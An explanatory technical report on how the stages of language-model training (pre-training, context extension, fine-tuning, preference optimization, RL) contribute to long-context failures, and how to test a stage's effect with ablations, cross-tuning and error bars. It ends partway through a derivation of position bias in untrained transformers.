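# Which training stage causes a language model's long-context failures: pre-training, fine-tuning or RLHF

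## How a long-context model is trained and tested

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token using its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the text that fits in its context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Early models had windows of a few hundred to two thousand tokens, while some 2026 models accept a million. A model with a longer window may not use everything in it. For example, a model that accepts a whole book may still miss a sentence halfway through.

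Liu, Lin and colleagues set the standard test for this failure in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They asked several models questions, such as who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, and supplied ten, twenty or thirty short Wikipedia passages with each. One passage contained the answer (Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen). A search system chose the others, which were related to the question but did not answer it. The researchers then changed only the position of the passage with the answer. Accuracy was usually highest when that passage was at the start or end of the input and lowest when it was in the middle, a pattern known as the U-shaped curve. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model of the time, the drop could exceed 20%. With twenty or thirty passages, its worst result was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages. It scored 88.3% when given only the passage with the answer. Researchers still use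 the test, and *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it on models as recent as DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2.

A model's long-context failures can have several causes. The model may have spent nearly all of its training on short texts. The later training that lengthened its context window may have been too brief or used poor text. The example conversations used in fine-tuning may have been short, or the scoring of answers in RLHF may have rewarded something other than careful reading. The fault may also lie in the network's design, in which case better data would help only to a limited extent.

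### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI has published the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for its Olmo 3 models, which makes them the clearest worked example. The models come in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and in versions with and without written-out reasoning, hence the ranges in the table. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give these figures:

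| Stage | Longest sequence, in tokens | Amount of data | What the loss rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8,192 | 5.5 to 5.9 trillion tokens | Predicting the next token of general text |
| Mid-training | 8,192 | 100 billion tokens per run | The same, on selected text |
| Context extension | 65,536 | 50 or 100 billion tokens | The same, with about a third of the data long |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 32,768 | 3.4 to 45 billion tokens | Reproducing a given response |
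| Preference optimization | 8,000 to 16,000 | 150,000 to 260,000 pairs | Favouring the better of two answers |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards | 2,048 for the prompt, 8,192 to 32,768 for the answer | 105,000 to 172,000 prompts | Answers that pass a check |

Pre-training supplies nearly all the text. At every position the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really follows, averaged over the sequence:

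$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Sequences at this stage are short to save compute. The compute used by attention, the operation that compares each token with those before it, grows with the square of the sequence length, so doubling the length quadruples it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 family, gives this as the reason for leaving long sequences to the end. Meta trained the largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens with a window of about 8,000 tokens (8K). *SmolLM3* (2025), Hugging Face's account of a small open model, reports 11.2 trillion tokens at 4K.

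Context extension keeps the same loss but trains on longer text, and usually also changes how the network encodes position. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares thirteen models, which used from 20 billion to about 800 billion tokens for this stage. Llama 3 used the most, extending its context from 8K to 128K tokens in six steps. Meta moved on from each step once scores on short tasks had recovered and the model could find a planted sentence anywhere in the longer input. Most recipes keep a majority of short text in the mix because too much long text hurts performance on short tasks. In a trial run by the Olmo team, a mix with two thirds long text lowered scores on ordinary short tasks by 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 points for a mix with one third.

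Mid-training continues next-token prediction on text that developers have selected for mathematics, code, reasoning or the logs of software agents. They mix in some of the earlier data so that the model keeps its general abilities. Mid-training now overlaps with context extension, and Hugging Face uses "mid-training" for both. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes mid-training in which the context length increases from 32K to 128K to 512K, with the loss computed only on selected tokens. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model mid-trained at 256K came within about five points of a conventionally extended one at lengths up to 128K, but trailed it by 14 points at 256K. The length in a stage's name is only the maximum sequence length. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports 600 billion tokens of mid-training in stages of 16K, 64K and 256K, and even in the 256K stage about 70% of the tokens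 came from sequences no longer than 16K.

The point at which context is extended also varies. According to Ettinger and colleagues, context extension came before mid-training for Llama 3.1, after mid-training for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and after supervised fine-tuning for GLM-4.5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has effectively no separate extension stage, since the sequence length rises from 4K through 16K and 64K to a million within a single run of 32 or 33 trillion tokens.

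The base model can now continue text but does not behave as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on prompts paired with the responses it should give. The loss is still next-token prediction, but usually only the response tokens count towards it. The examples tend to be very short. In the public mixture used for OLMo 2, the median example is 262 tokens long and 99% are shorter than about 1,650, according to *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026). Llama 3's examples average 846 tokens. They include long-context examples of about 38,000 tokens each, but these make up only 0.11% of the examples, roughly 5% of all tokens and, because their final answers are brief, under 0.3% of the answer tokens. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), however, describes fine-tuning on 660 billion tokens at a context length of 131K, which is more text than most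 models get for context extension.

Preference optimization takes a prompt *x* with a better answer *y*<sub>w</sub> and a worse one *y*<sub>l</sub>. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> the model as it stood at the start, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that controls how far the model may drift. The loss falls when the better answer gains more probability than the worse one, relative to the starting point. The comparison is between whole answers, so a pair teaches long reading only if the better answer is better because of something far back in the prompt. In Llama 3's preference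 data, where an example averages about 1,042 tokens, there is little room for that. Hugging Face used a variant called anchored preference optimization (APO), which it found more stable, on examples of up to 24K.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* traces the recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which had three steps, starting with supervised fine-tuning. That history helps explain why people often say "RLHF" when they mean everything that happens after the base model. Because this report needs to distinguish the stages, "RLHF" below has only the narrow sense, and "post-training" covers all the stages from supervised fine-tuning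 onwards. Some current models have had hardly any RLHF in the narrow sense. For V4, for example, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with a language model that grades answers against written criteria, then trained the final model to imitate more than ten specialist models on text that the final model itself generated.

In RL with verifiable rewards, an automatic check scores each answer, for example by testing whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. The model writes several answers to each prompt (eight, for Olmo 3), and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. "Long-context reinforcement learning" could refer to training with long prompts or with long answers, which teach different things. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) limited prompts and answers to 2,048 tokens each. Olmo 3 kept that limit for prompts but allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, which trained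 it to write long answers from short inputs. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) does the reverse, with inputs that grow from 32K to 128K tokens in three steps and outputs of at most 2,048.

### Attention and position

Nearly all these models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers in which each token of the input has its own vector, a list of numbers that the layers revise. Attention moves information between tokens. Three learned matrices, the projections, turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what the current token needs, the key for what a token has to offer, and the value for what it passes on. The layer multiplies the current query with each key, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values under those weights:

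$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts} v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a query or key. The condition *s* ≤ *t* makes the attention causal, meaning that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Position therefore matters even without explicit position encoding. The first token can influence every token after it, while the last can influence only itself. If a question comes after a document, the network processes the document without using the question.

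Each layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of overwriting it. This residual connection gives a token's own information a direct route to the last layer. Attention weights must add up to one, so attention has to go somewhere even when nothing in the input is relevant. Trained models often put the surplus on the first token, whatever it is, which researchers call an attention sink. *Found in the Middle* (2024) found a related bias toward documents at the beginning and end of the input, which received more attention whatever order the documents came in.

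Most models use rotary encoding to represent position. The network splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the product of a query and a key depends on the distance between them. Some pairs rotate fast and register small distances, while others rotate very slowly and register large ones. With Olmo 3's settings, the slowest pair needs about 2.5 million tokens for one full rotation, so training at 8,192 tokens covers about a third of one percent of that rotation. Longer inputs produce angles that did not occur in training.

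Developers respond by slowing all the rotations or by using YaRN, which compresses the slow rotations into the range covered in training and leaves the fast ones unchanged. A more drastic option is to remove the rotations during context extension. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that a relative of Olmo 3 scored 85.0 on a 64K test with the rotations removed and 76.9 with YaRN.

### What the tests measure

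In the simplest kind of test, the model must retrieve one odd sentence, the needle, from a long stretch of unrelated text. Liu and colleagues used a stripped-down version with 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, in which the model had to return the partner of a given identifier. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at this, while several other models did worst when the pair was in the middle of the input. Passing shows little more than that the model can match and copy text across a distance.

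RULER, another synthetic benchmark, adds harder versions of the needle test and tasks that require counting over the input. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's RULER score falls from 96.1 at 4K to 79.7 at 65K. HELMET mixes more applied tasks, including retrieval, summarization and learning a task from examples in the prompt. The two benchmarks can rank models differently. In the Olmo team's comparison at 65K, Mistral Small 3.1 scores higher than Gemma 3 27B on RULER (88.8 to 84.6) but lower on HELMET (43.3 to 48.6). The Olmo team used RULER to choose its recipe and did not use HELMET until the end, so for Olmo 3 the HELMET score is the fairer measure of how well the training generalized.

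MRCR is a harder test of memory. A long conversation contains several nearly identical items, such as poems on one subject, and the model must reproduce a particular one, so finding a passage of the right kind is not enough. *TrajLong* (2026) averages the score over versions with two, four and eight such items. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) extended the smaller Olmo 3 to 256K with two selections of long documents, and after supervised fine-tuning both versions scored only about 14 or 15% on MRCR. Multi-document question answering, the test from *Lost in the Middle*, falls between these extremes because the distractors resemble the answer passage in subject, but only one passage answers the question.

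These benchmarks mostly test recall (finding one fact) and combining many facts, as in counting or comparing. Users also run into other failures. In a long programming session, the model may work from an outdated version of a file that has changed several times. It may stop following an instruction from the first page, such as to answer only in French, fifty thousand tokens later. When the output must be long, the model may stop early or contradict what it wrote before.

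These failures probably don't all have the same cause. A model may recall distant text poorly because training never exposed its position encoding to such distances. It may count poorly across a document because ordinary long texts rarely contain counting exercises. Ettinger and colleagues added artificial ones to scientific papers for this reason. The final answers in Llama 3's long fine-tuning examples average about 740 tokens, so these examples train the model to read long texts but not to write them. A model may stop following an early instruction because its training conversations were too short for the problem to arise, and more context-extension training would not obviously fix that.

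## What it means to hold a training stage responsible, and how to test it

Suppose a finished model scores 45 out of 100 on a long-context test, and its developers want to know whether the context extension or the fine-tuning data is responsible. They can compare it with a model trained by the same recipe, except with a single stage left out or done differently. The difference between the two scores is the stage effect. The developers can't identify the responsible stage by inspecting the finished model's weights, because every stage changed the same weights in turn and the final values don't show which stage changed them.

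Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, make this exact. They treat training as a sequence of *K* updates to the weights, and a stage *S* as some subset of those updates. Write θ<sub>K</sub> for the final weights, and θ<sub>K</sub>(0<sub>S</sub>) for the weights that the run would have reached without the updates in *S* but with all the others. If γ(*x*, θ) is the score on a test input *x* of a model with weights θ, the effect of the stage is

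$$\tau_S = \gamma(x, \theta_K) - \gamma(x, \theta_K(0_S))$$

The value is positive if the stage helped and negative if it hurt. In a long-context test, *x* might be a long report with a question about page 30, and γ might be the log-probability of the right answer. The effect is specific to one model and one test. For example, the same fine-tuning run can make a model better at following instructions but worse at recalling information from the middle of a document.

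Leaving out pre-training tells us little about its effect. Fine-tuning would start from random weights and the score would fall to about zero, so the entire score would be attributed to pre-training, whatever text it used. People who suspect pre-training think that other text or another objective would have worked better, so they need a comparison with a replacement, such as the same number of tokens with more long documents. A stage effect can therefore also compare a stage with a substitute, and a claim that a stage "caused" a failure is incomplete without a specified substitute.

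### Estimating the effect without retraining

Training a second model for every suspect stage takes a lot of compute, so Zhang, Du and colleagues estimate each stage's effect from a log of the original run, in three steps.

They begin with a single update, *t*. The log shows exactly how far it moved the weights, so its effect immediately afterwards is known. Next they carry this displacement through the rest of training. Each later update starts from slightly different weights than it would have done without update *t*, so its gradient is slightly different too. To a first-order approximation, the change in the gradient is the displacement multiplied by the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. With η for the learning rate, and leaving out momentum and weight decay, which the full version includes, a displacement δ changes at each later update as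 follows:

$$\delta_{k+1} = (I - \eta_k H_k)\,\delta_k$$

Later training shrinks the displacement in directions where the loss curves upwards and leaves it almost alone where the loss is flat. At the end of the run this gives *E*<sub>t</sub>, an estimate of how much update *t* shifted the final weights. The last step multiplies that shift by the gradient of the score, which converts a change in weights into a change in score, and adds up the results for all the updates in the stage:

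$$\hat{\tau}_S = \nabla_\theta \gamma(x, \theta_K)^{\top} \sum_{t \in S} E_t$$

The result is the accountability attribution score (AA-Score). Because *E*<sub>t</sub> does not depend on the test, an auditor can compute it once and reuse it for other questions.

The researchers compared their estimates with real retraining. They saved a checkpoint at each stage boundary, dropped one stage, and started the next from the checkpoint saved before the dropped stage. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between the estimates and the retrained results averaged about 0.95. For a Gemma 3 language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, the correlations for the three stages were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97. For a network that classified photographs of faces, they were only 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84. A high correlation means that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects across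 test items, but the estimates may still be the wrong size.

For now the definition is more useful than the estimator, which is far from being able to establish which stage caused a production model's failures. The estimator's error bound grows with the square of the total size of the stage's updates, and exponentially with the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training. Pre-training, the stage many people suspect, comes first and makes the largest changes, so its estimate is the least trustworthy. The derivation also assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, but developers mostly train language models with a different optimizer, AdamW. The full calculation scales with the square of the number of parameters. The largest model in the researchers' runtime tests had 410 million parameters, of which fine-tuning adjusted only about 788,000, and they describe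 the extension to large models as an open question.

In another experiment, they planted poisoned images in the training data of an image classifier. When the images were concentrated in a few batches, the score identified those batches well, but it distinguished between batches less well when every batch contained some. Long documents can also be spread throughout training. DeepSeek-V4, for example, had no separate context-extension stage to remove, so an investigator would have to test the effect of a type of data instead.

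### Why before-and-after scores are not enough

Researchers usually test the checkpoints from before and after a stage and attribute the difference to that stage. This is correct for the last stage of training, because a model that skips it is the earlier checkpoint. The comparison is incomplete for any other stage, because it leaves out how later stages change the weights that stage produced.

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained models of 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One model's text included a large and varied set of reasoning examples. Another's included the same set plus a small collection of high-quality worked solutions. After pre-training, the two averaged 64.09 and 64.07, so comparing them at that point would suggest that the extra collection had no effect. After identical fine-tuning, they averaged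 46.70 and 50.95. The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so the fall from 64 is not meaningful, but the gap between the models shows a benefit of about four points that was not visible after pre-training. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the same pattern, in which pre-training data can create latent capabilities that only post-training activates.

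The opposite error is also possible. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, a small open model. Before fine-tuning, scores kept improving up to the last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning for instruction following, the 3-trillion-token model did up to 3% worse on an instruction benchmark than the 2.3-trillion-token model, and overall it was back at about the level of the 1.5-trillion-token model. Someone who tested only the base model would miss the harm that the last 0.7 trillion tokens did to the fine-tuned model. The researchers argue that longer pre-training makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. In smaller models, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer pre-training had lasted.

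Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in OLMo-7B, at least up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may depend on the ratio of data to parameters. Neither experiment tested long contexts. Together they show that two base models with equal scores can respond differently to the same fine-tuning, and there is no obvious reason why this would not also hold for scores at 64K.

### When one stage's value depends on another

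Here is an invented example. A developer starts from one pre-trained model and builds four versions of it, with and without context extension, and with SFT examples that are either all short or of mixed length. The scores on a 64K test are:

| Invented scores | Short SFT | Mixed-length SFT |
|---|---|---|
| No context extension | 20 | 25 |
| Context extension | 45 | 75 |

Mixed-length SFT data adds 5 points on the base without extension and 30 on the extended one. Context extension adds 25 points with short SFT data and 50 with mixed. Two research groups could each run a clean experiment on this model family, using different bases, and publish opposite conclusions about fine-tuning data. One would report that it hardly matters and the other that it adds 30 points, and each would be right about the base it used.

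The best version beats the worst by 55 points, but two ways of dividing those points between the stages give the wrong total. Making each change alone gains 25 and 5 points, or 30 in total. Removing each change from the best version loses 50 and 30 points, or 80 in total. The 25 points missing from the first total appear only when both changes are present, and the second total counts them twice.

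One can force a split of the total gain by averaging each change's contribution over the two possible orders. Starting from 20, extension adds 25 and the better SFT data then adds 30. In the other order, the SFT data adds 5 and extension then adds 50. The averages are 37.5 for extension and 17.5 for the SFT data, which sum to the total gain of 55. Game theorists use the same rule to divide a team's winnings among its members.

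The rule is a convention, and someone else could instead credit each stage with the points it added in the order training happened. Context extension usually comes before SFT, so extension would get 25 points and SFT 30, which makes SFT look more important. If a developer extended the context after SFT, this second rule would give 50 to extension and 5 to SFT. A third rule divides the 55 points in proportion to what each change achieves alone, about 46 to 9. All these rules use the same four scores, and no further test of the four models would show which rule is correct.

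Shares make sense when causes add up. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. Physics has a law for each force, so we can calculate and compare the accelerations they produce. The counterpart in training would be SFT data that added the same number of points to every base. We can easily check this with all four cells of the table. If the effects add up, 75 − 45 − 25 + 20 should be zero, but it is 25. Philosophers still disagree about whether the causes of a single event come in degrees. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) argue that people do think of causes in degrees, and that doing so helps scientists select causes and set priorities.

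A developer usually doesn't need the shares, only how much a change would improve the model they have. Better SFT data would add 30 points to the model that scores 45. For the model that scores 25, SFT data is no longer the problem, and extension would add 50 points. Both gains are stage effects as defined above, with the rest of the recipe stated.

### Six experimental designs

Experimenters have several ways to get at a stage effect or at some part of one.

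| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint series | When in training a score rose or fell | Whether the finished model would have been better without that stretch of training |
| Rerun without a stage | The stage's effect in one particular recipe | Its effect in other recipes |
| Swapped data | Whether a behaviour follows the base model or the fine-tuning data | Which property of the base or the data is responsible |
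| Varied dose | The shape of the effect, including thresholds | Whether the added data helped or the data it displaced had been harmful |
| Weights restored from an earlier checkpoint | Where in the network a change sits, and whether one can undo it | Which training examples produced the change |
| Training from scratch | The effect of pre-training choices, with everything else under control | Whether the result holds at production size |

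A checkpoint series takes little compute where developers have published their checkpoints. Its weakness is that developers lower the learning rate during a run, so the OLMo-1B checkpoints, for example, differed in learning rate as well as token count. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained tiny models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch and lowered the learning rate to zero in every one. Longer pre-training again made the models more fragile.

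A rerun comes closest to the definition, but the experimenter still has to choose a control and the settings for later stages. If leaving out a stage also means less training, the stage's apparent benefit might come from extra training of any kind, so a careful control replaces the stage with the same number of tokens of ordinary text. Zhang, Du and colleagues kept the later settings fixed, whereas Springer and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each checkpoint, as a competent developer would. With fixed settings, a stage can look important just because changing it leaves the next stage with a learning rate that doesn't suit its starting weights.

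A plain rerun also doesn't show whether more of a later stage could make up for the loss. Akter and colleagues tested this by doubling the fine-tuning data for their baseline, which had seen no reasoning examples in pre-training. Its average score rose from 26.62 to 34.01. The weakest model with reasoning data in pre-training scored 37.33 after the ordinary amount of fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning cannot replace early exposure. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a single doubling, which closed about two thirds of the gap to the weakest model, though much less of the gap to the best one (50.95).

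Testing several amounts of a type of training data can reveal a threshold that an all-or-nothing comparison would miss. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models of 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In the pre-training text, one setting was common and appeared in problems with up to 20 operations, while another was rare and appeared only in the simplest problems, which had two. The researchers varied how much of the pre-training text used the rare setting, then applied identical reinforcement learning in which both settings were equally frequent. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over to the rare setting, even on problems with 20 operations, when that setting made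 up 1% of the pre-training text, but not when it made up 0.1% or none.

This is a real example of the dependence in the invented table, since the same reinforcement learning improved one base model a great deal and another hardly at all. Long documents might work similarly, with a small share in pre-training giving later stages enough to build on, but these experiments did not involve long contexts. The 1% figure comes from very small models and artificial text, so we shouldn't expect the same figure elsewhere.

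To restore weights, the experimenter copies part of an earlier checkpoint into the finished model, for instance only the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes, and runs the test again. If the score recovers, the stage in between must have changed those matrices for the worse, and the rest of the network can still use the old ones. If it doesn't recover, the result is hard to interpret, because the damage may lie elsewhere or the other layers may have adapted to the new matrices so that the old ones no longer fit. Another limitation is that the test runs on a combined network that no training run produced.

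Training from scratch gives researchers the most control, but it is also the most expensive option. Akter and colleagues used 512 H100 processors for pre-training, and their sequences were still only 8,192 tokens long. Researchers with smaller budgets use smaller models, but a result from a small model may not hold for a large one, as the difference between OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B shows.

### Cross-tuning

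A university laboratory can afford to swap the fine-tuning data between two base models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) did this carefully, though it studied cognitive biases rather than long context. Language models show many of the irrational tendencies psychologists have found in people. For example, a model may favour a treatment with a "90% survival rate" over one with a "10% mortality rate". Earlier work had found stronger biases in fine-tuned models than in their base models. This suggested that the fine-tuning data was the cause, but fine-tuning might only have brought out biases the base models already had.

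The researchers chose two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, because the usual fine-tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. One such bias is letting a conclusion's believability affect whether an argument is judged valid. On one measure of this bias, where zero means none, fine-tuning took OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5 from −0.03 to 0.50. OLMo was instruction-tuned on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks in a question-and-answer format. If the data caused the difference, swapping the datasets should swap the directions of these biases.

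They therefore fine-tuned each model on each dataset and ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds. To save compute, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2. They checked that their version of each original pairing achieved at least 85% of the gain in general knowledge from full fine-tuning.

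They then measured 32 biases in every model. Thirty came from a benchmark with a thousand test cases for each bias. It compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt designed to trigger the bias, and scales the difference to a score between −1 and 1. To test for anchoring, for instance, the second prompt asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74% before asking what allocation it chooses. Each model therefore had a list of 32 scores, and they tested whether lists from models with the same base were more alike than lists from models trained on the same data.

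The models grouped more clearly by base than by instruction data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. An algorithm that looked for two groups without knowing the labels also reached 0.104. When the data had a separate score for each scenario, the groups the algorithm found matched the two bases with two exceptions. On the biases that had first set the models apart, most versions of OLMo stayed negative and most versions of T5 stayed positive, whichever instruction data they had received.

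The researchers conclude that pre-training is the main source of the biases. Their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that the biases follow the base model. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their pre-training text, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. Each base model also comes from a single pre-training run, so the three seeds cover the randomness of fine-tuning but not that of pre-training. The groups are real, since random relabelling rarely scored as well, but the silhouette score of 0.104 is low, which means they overlap a good deal. In the scenario-level data, grouping by instruction data was also statistically significant, with a score of 0.034 against 0.066 for grouping by base model.

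LoRA might also exaggerate the base model's influence, because it freezes the original weights. Itzhak and colleagues address this fairly well using Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B models that other people had already fully fine-tuned on the same two datasets, Tulu-2 and a set of shared ChatGPT conversations. Those models also grouped by base model.

None of this shows that long-context failures follow the base model, though they might in some cases. If recall from the middle of a document depends on how the network learned to handle distance, it should follow the base model. A base model has had little occasion to learn to keep following an instruction over fifty turns of conversation, so the SFT data could matter more there. To apply cross-tuning to long context, an experimenter would need two base models whose profiles differ clearly at the same length, and two instruction sets that differ in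 how much distant text their answers require. Swapping two sets of short examples would show little, since neither would train the model to use distant text.

### How large a difference has to be

All these designs come down to subtracting one score from another, and both scores contain noise. Take a test with 500 items on which a model gets 60% right. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a score and the one that an unlimited supply of similar items would give, is

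$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

If two models are tested independently, each on its own 500 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 × 2.2 ≈ 3.1 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±6 points, so a four-point difference could easily be chance. In the invented table, the 5 points that SFT data adds on the base without extension would also fall just inside the margin, which is about ±5.2 at those lower scores.

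Testing both models on the same items helps at no extra cost. Some items are hard for every model, and when both models face the same ones, that part of the luck cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the paired error, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual items:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

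With ρ = 0.5, the margin in the example shrinks from ±6 to about ±4.3. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired error of a difference is about as large as the error of one model's own score, which corresponds to ρ of about 0.5. Two models that differ in only one training stage should agree more than an average pair, and with ρ = 0.8 the margin would be about ±2.7.

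A model's answer to the same question may also vary between attempts. According to *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), scores from repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, and the variation was largest on two mathematics tests with only 30 and 40 questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces this variation. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant, by 8 points for a paired one, and by only 2 to 4 points if the experimenter also averages over many answers.

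Long-context benchmarks can have fewer independent items than they appear to. Good test documents take a lot of work to write, so benchmark writers may ask many questions about each one, and a model that fails to follow a document will tend to get several of them wrong. Miller found this problem in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44, but accounting for the shared passages tripled it to 1.34. Moving one fact to ten positions in the same document creates the same problem.

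Adding test items does not reduce the randomness of training itself. The random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks comparing recipes for teaching models to reason in Greek, then retrained one recipe, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread of 7.7 points, which was larger than every difference they had been interpreting. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to reliably detect their largest effect (6.3 points), and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Three runs are too few to measure the spread well, and these look more like two normal runs and a bad one than ordinary scatter. In either case, a single run of each recipe could have misled them.

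Scores on other tasks vary less between seeds. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the standard deviation across five seeds was about 4.3 points on one language task and 0.3 points on another (variances of 18.22 and 0.07). The seed can also affect behaviour, as in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), where a small Llama model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. An experimenter therefore has to measure seed noise on the long-context test in question, because a figure from another benchmark may not apply.

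Suppose that each model's score varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the paired error from 500 items is 2.2 points, as above. With one training run per recipe, the two kinds of noise combine to give a margin of about ±7 points on the difference. Using four times as many items would reduce it to ±5.9, and using four runs per recipe instead would reduce it to ±5.1. Which is cheaper depends on the stage. Most laboratories can afford four fine-tuning runs with LoRA, but almost none can afford four pre-training runs of a large model.

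Showing that two stages depend on each other takes even more data, because the calculation uses all four cells of the table and each adds noise. With 500 separate items per cell, the margin of error on the 25-point interaction in the invented example would be about ±8 points, not counting variation between seeds. That is small enough to clearly detect an interaction of 25 points, but too large to detect one of 5.

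## The view that the weakness comes from the architecture

On this view, the root of long-context failures is the network's design, which developers settle before training starts. A weakness in the design would be there whatever the pre-training data and whatever fine-tuning or RLHF followed. Part of the support is a mathematical result that a transformer favours some positions in its input even when its weights are random. The rest comes from OlmPool, a large experiment in which researchers varied small details of the design and kept the training data the same.

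### Position bias at initialization

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) starts with an untrained network. Its queries and keys are random, so their products are close to zero, and attention gives about the same weight to every token it can reach. The tenth token takes a plain average of the first ten, and the hundredth takes an average of the first hundred.

A single layer of this kind gives every position equal weight, but adding a second gives the early tokens more influence. With an input of four tokens, the last token holds an average of four averages after two layers. The first token contributes to all four averages, while the fourth contributes to only one. The four tokens' shares of the total influence on the last token are 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%, from first to last.

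For a long input, let *x* be the position as a fraction of the length, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The influence of position *x* on the last token after *H* layers is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{(\ln 1/x)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$$

Influence here means how much the network's output at the last token changes when the vector at *x* changes slightly. A value of 1 means the position has an equal share of the influence. Every layer after the first adds a factor of ln(1/*x*), which is large near the start of the input and zero at the end.

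This formula leaves out the residual connections, which carry each token's own vector past the attention step. Suppose that each layer takes a share α of its output from attention and keeps 1 − α of the vector it received. A path from an input token to the output then goes through attention in some number *r* of the layers and skips it in the others, and adding up all the paths gives

$$\rho^{\text{res}}_H(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{H} w_r\,\rho_r(x) + w_0\,\delta(1-x), \qquad w_r = \binom{H}{r}\,\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}$$

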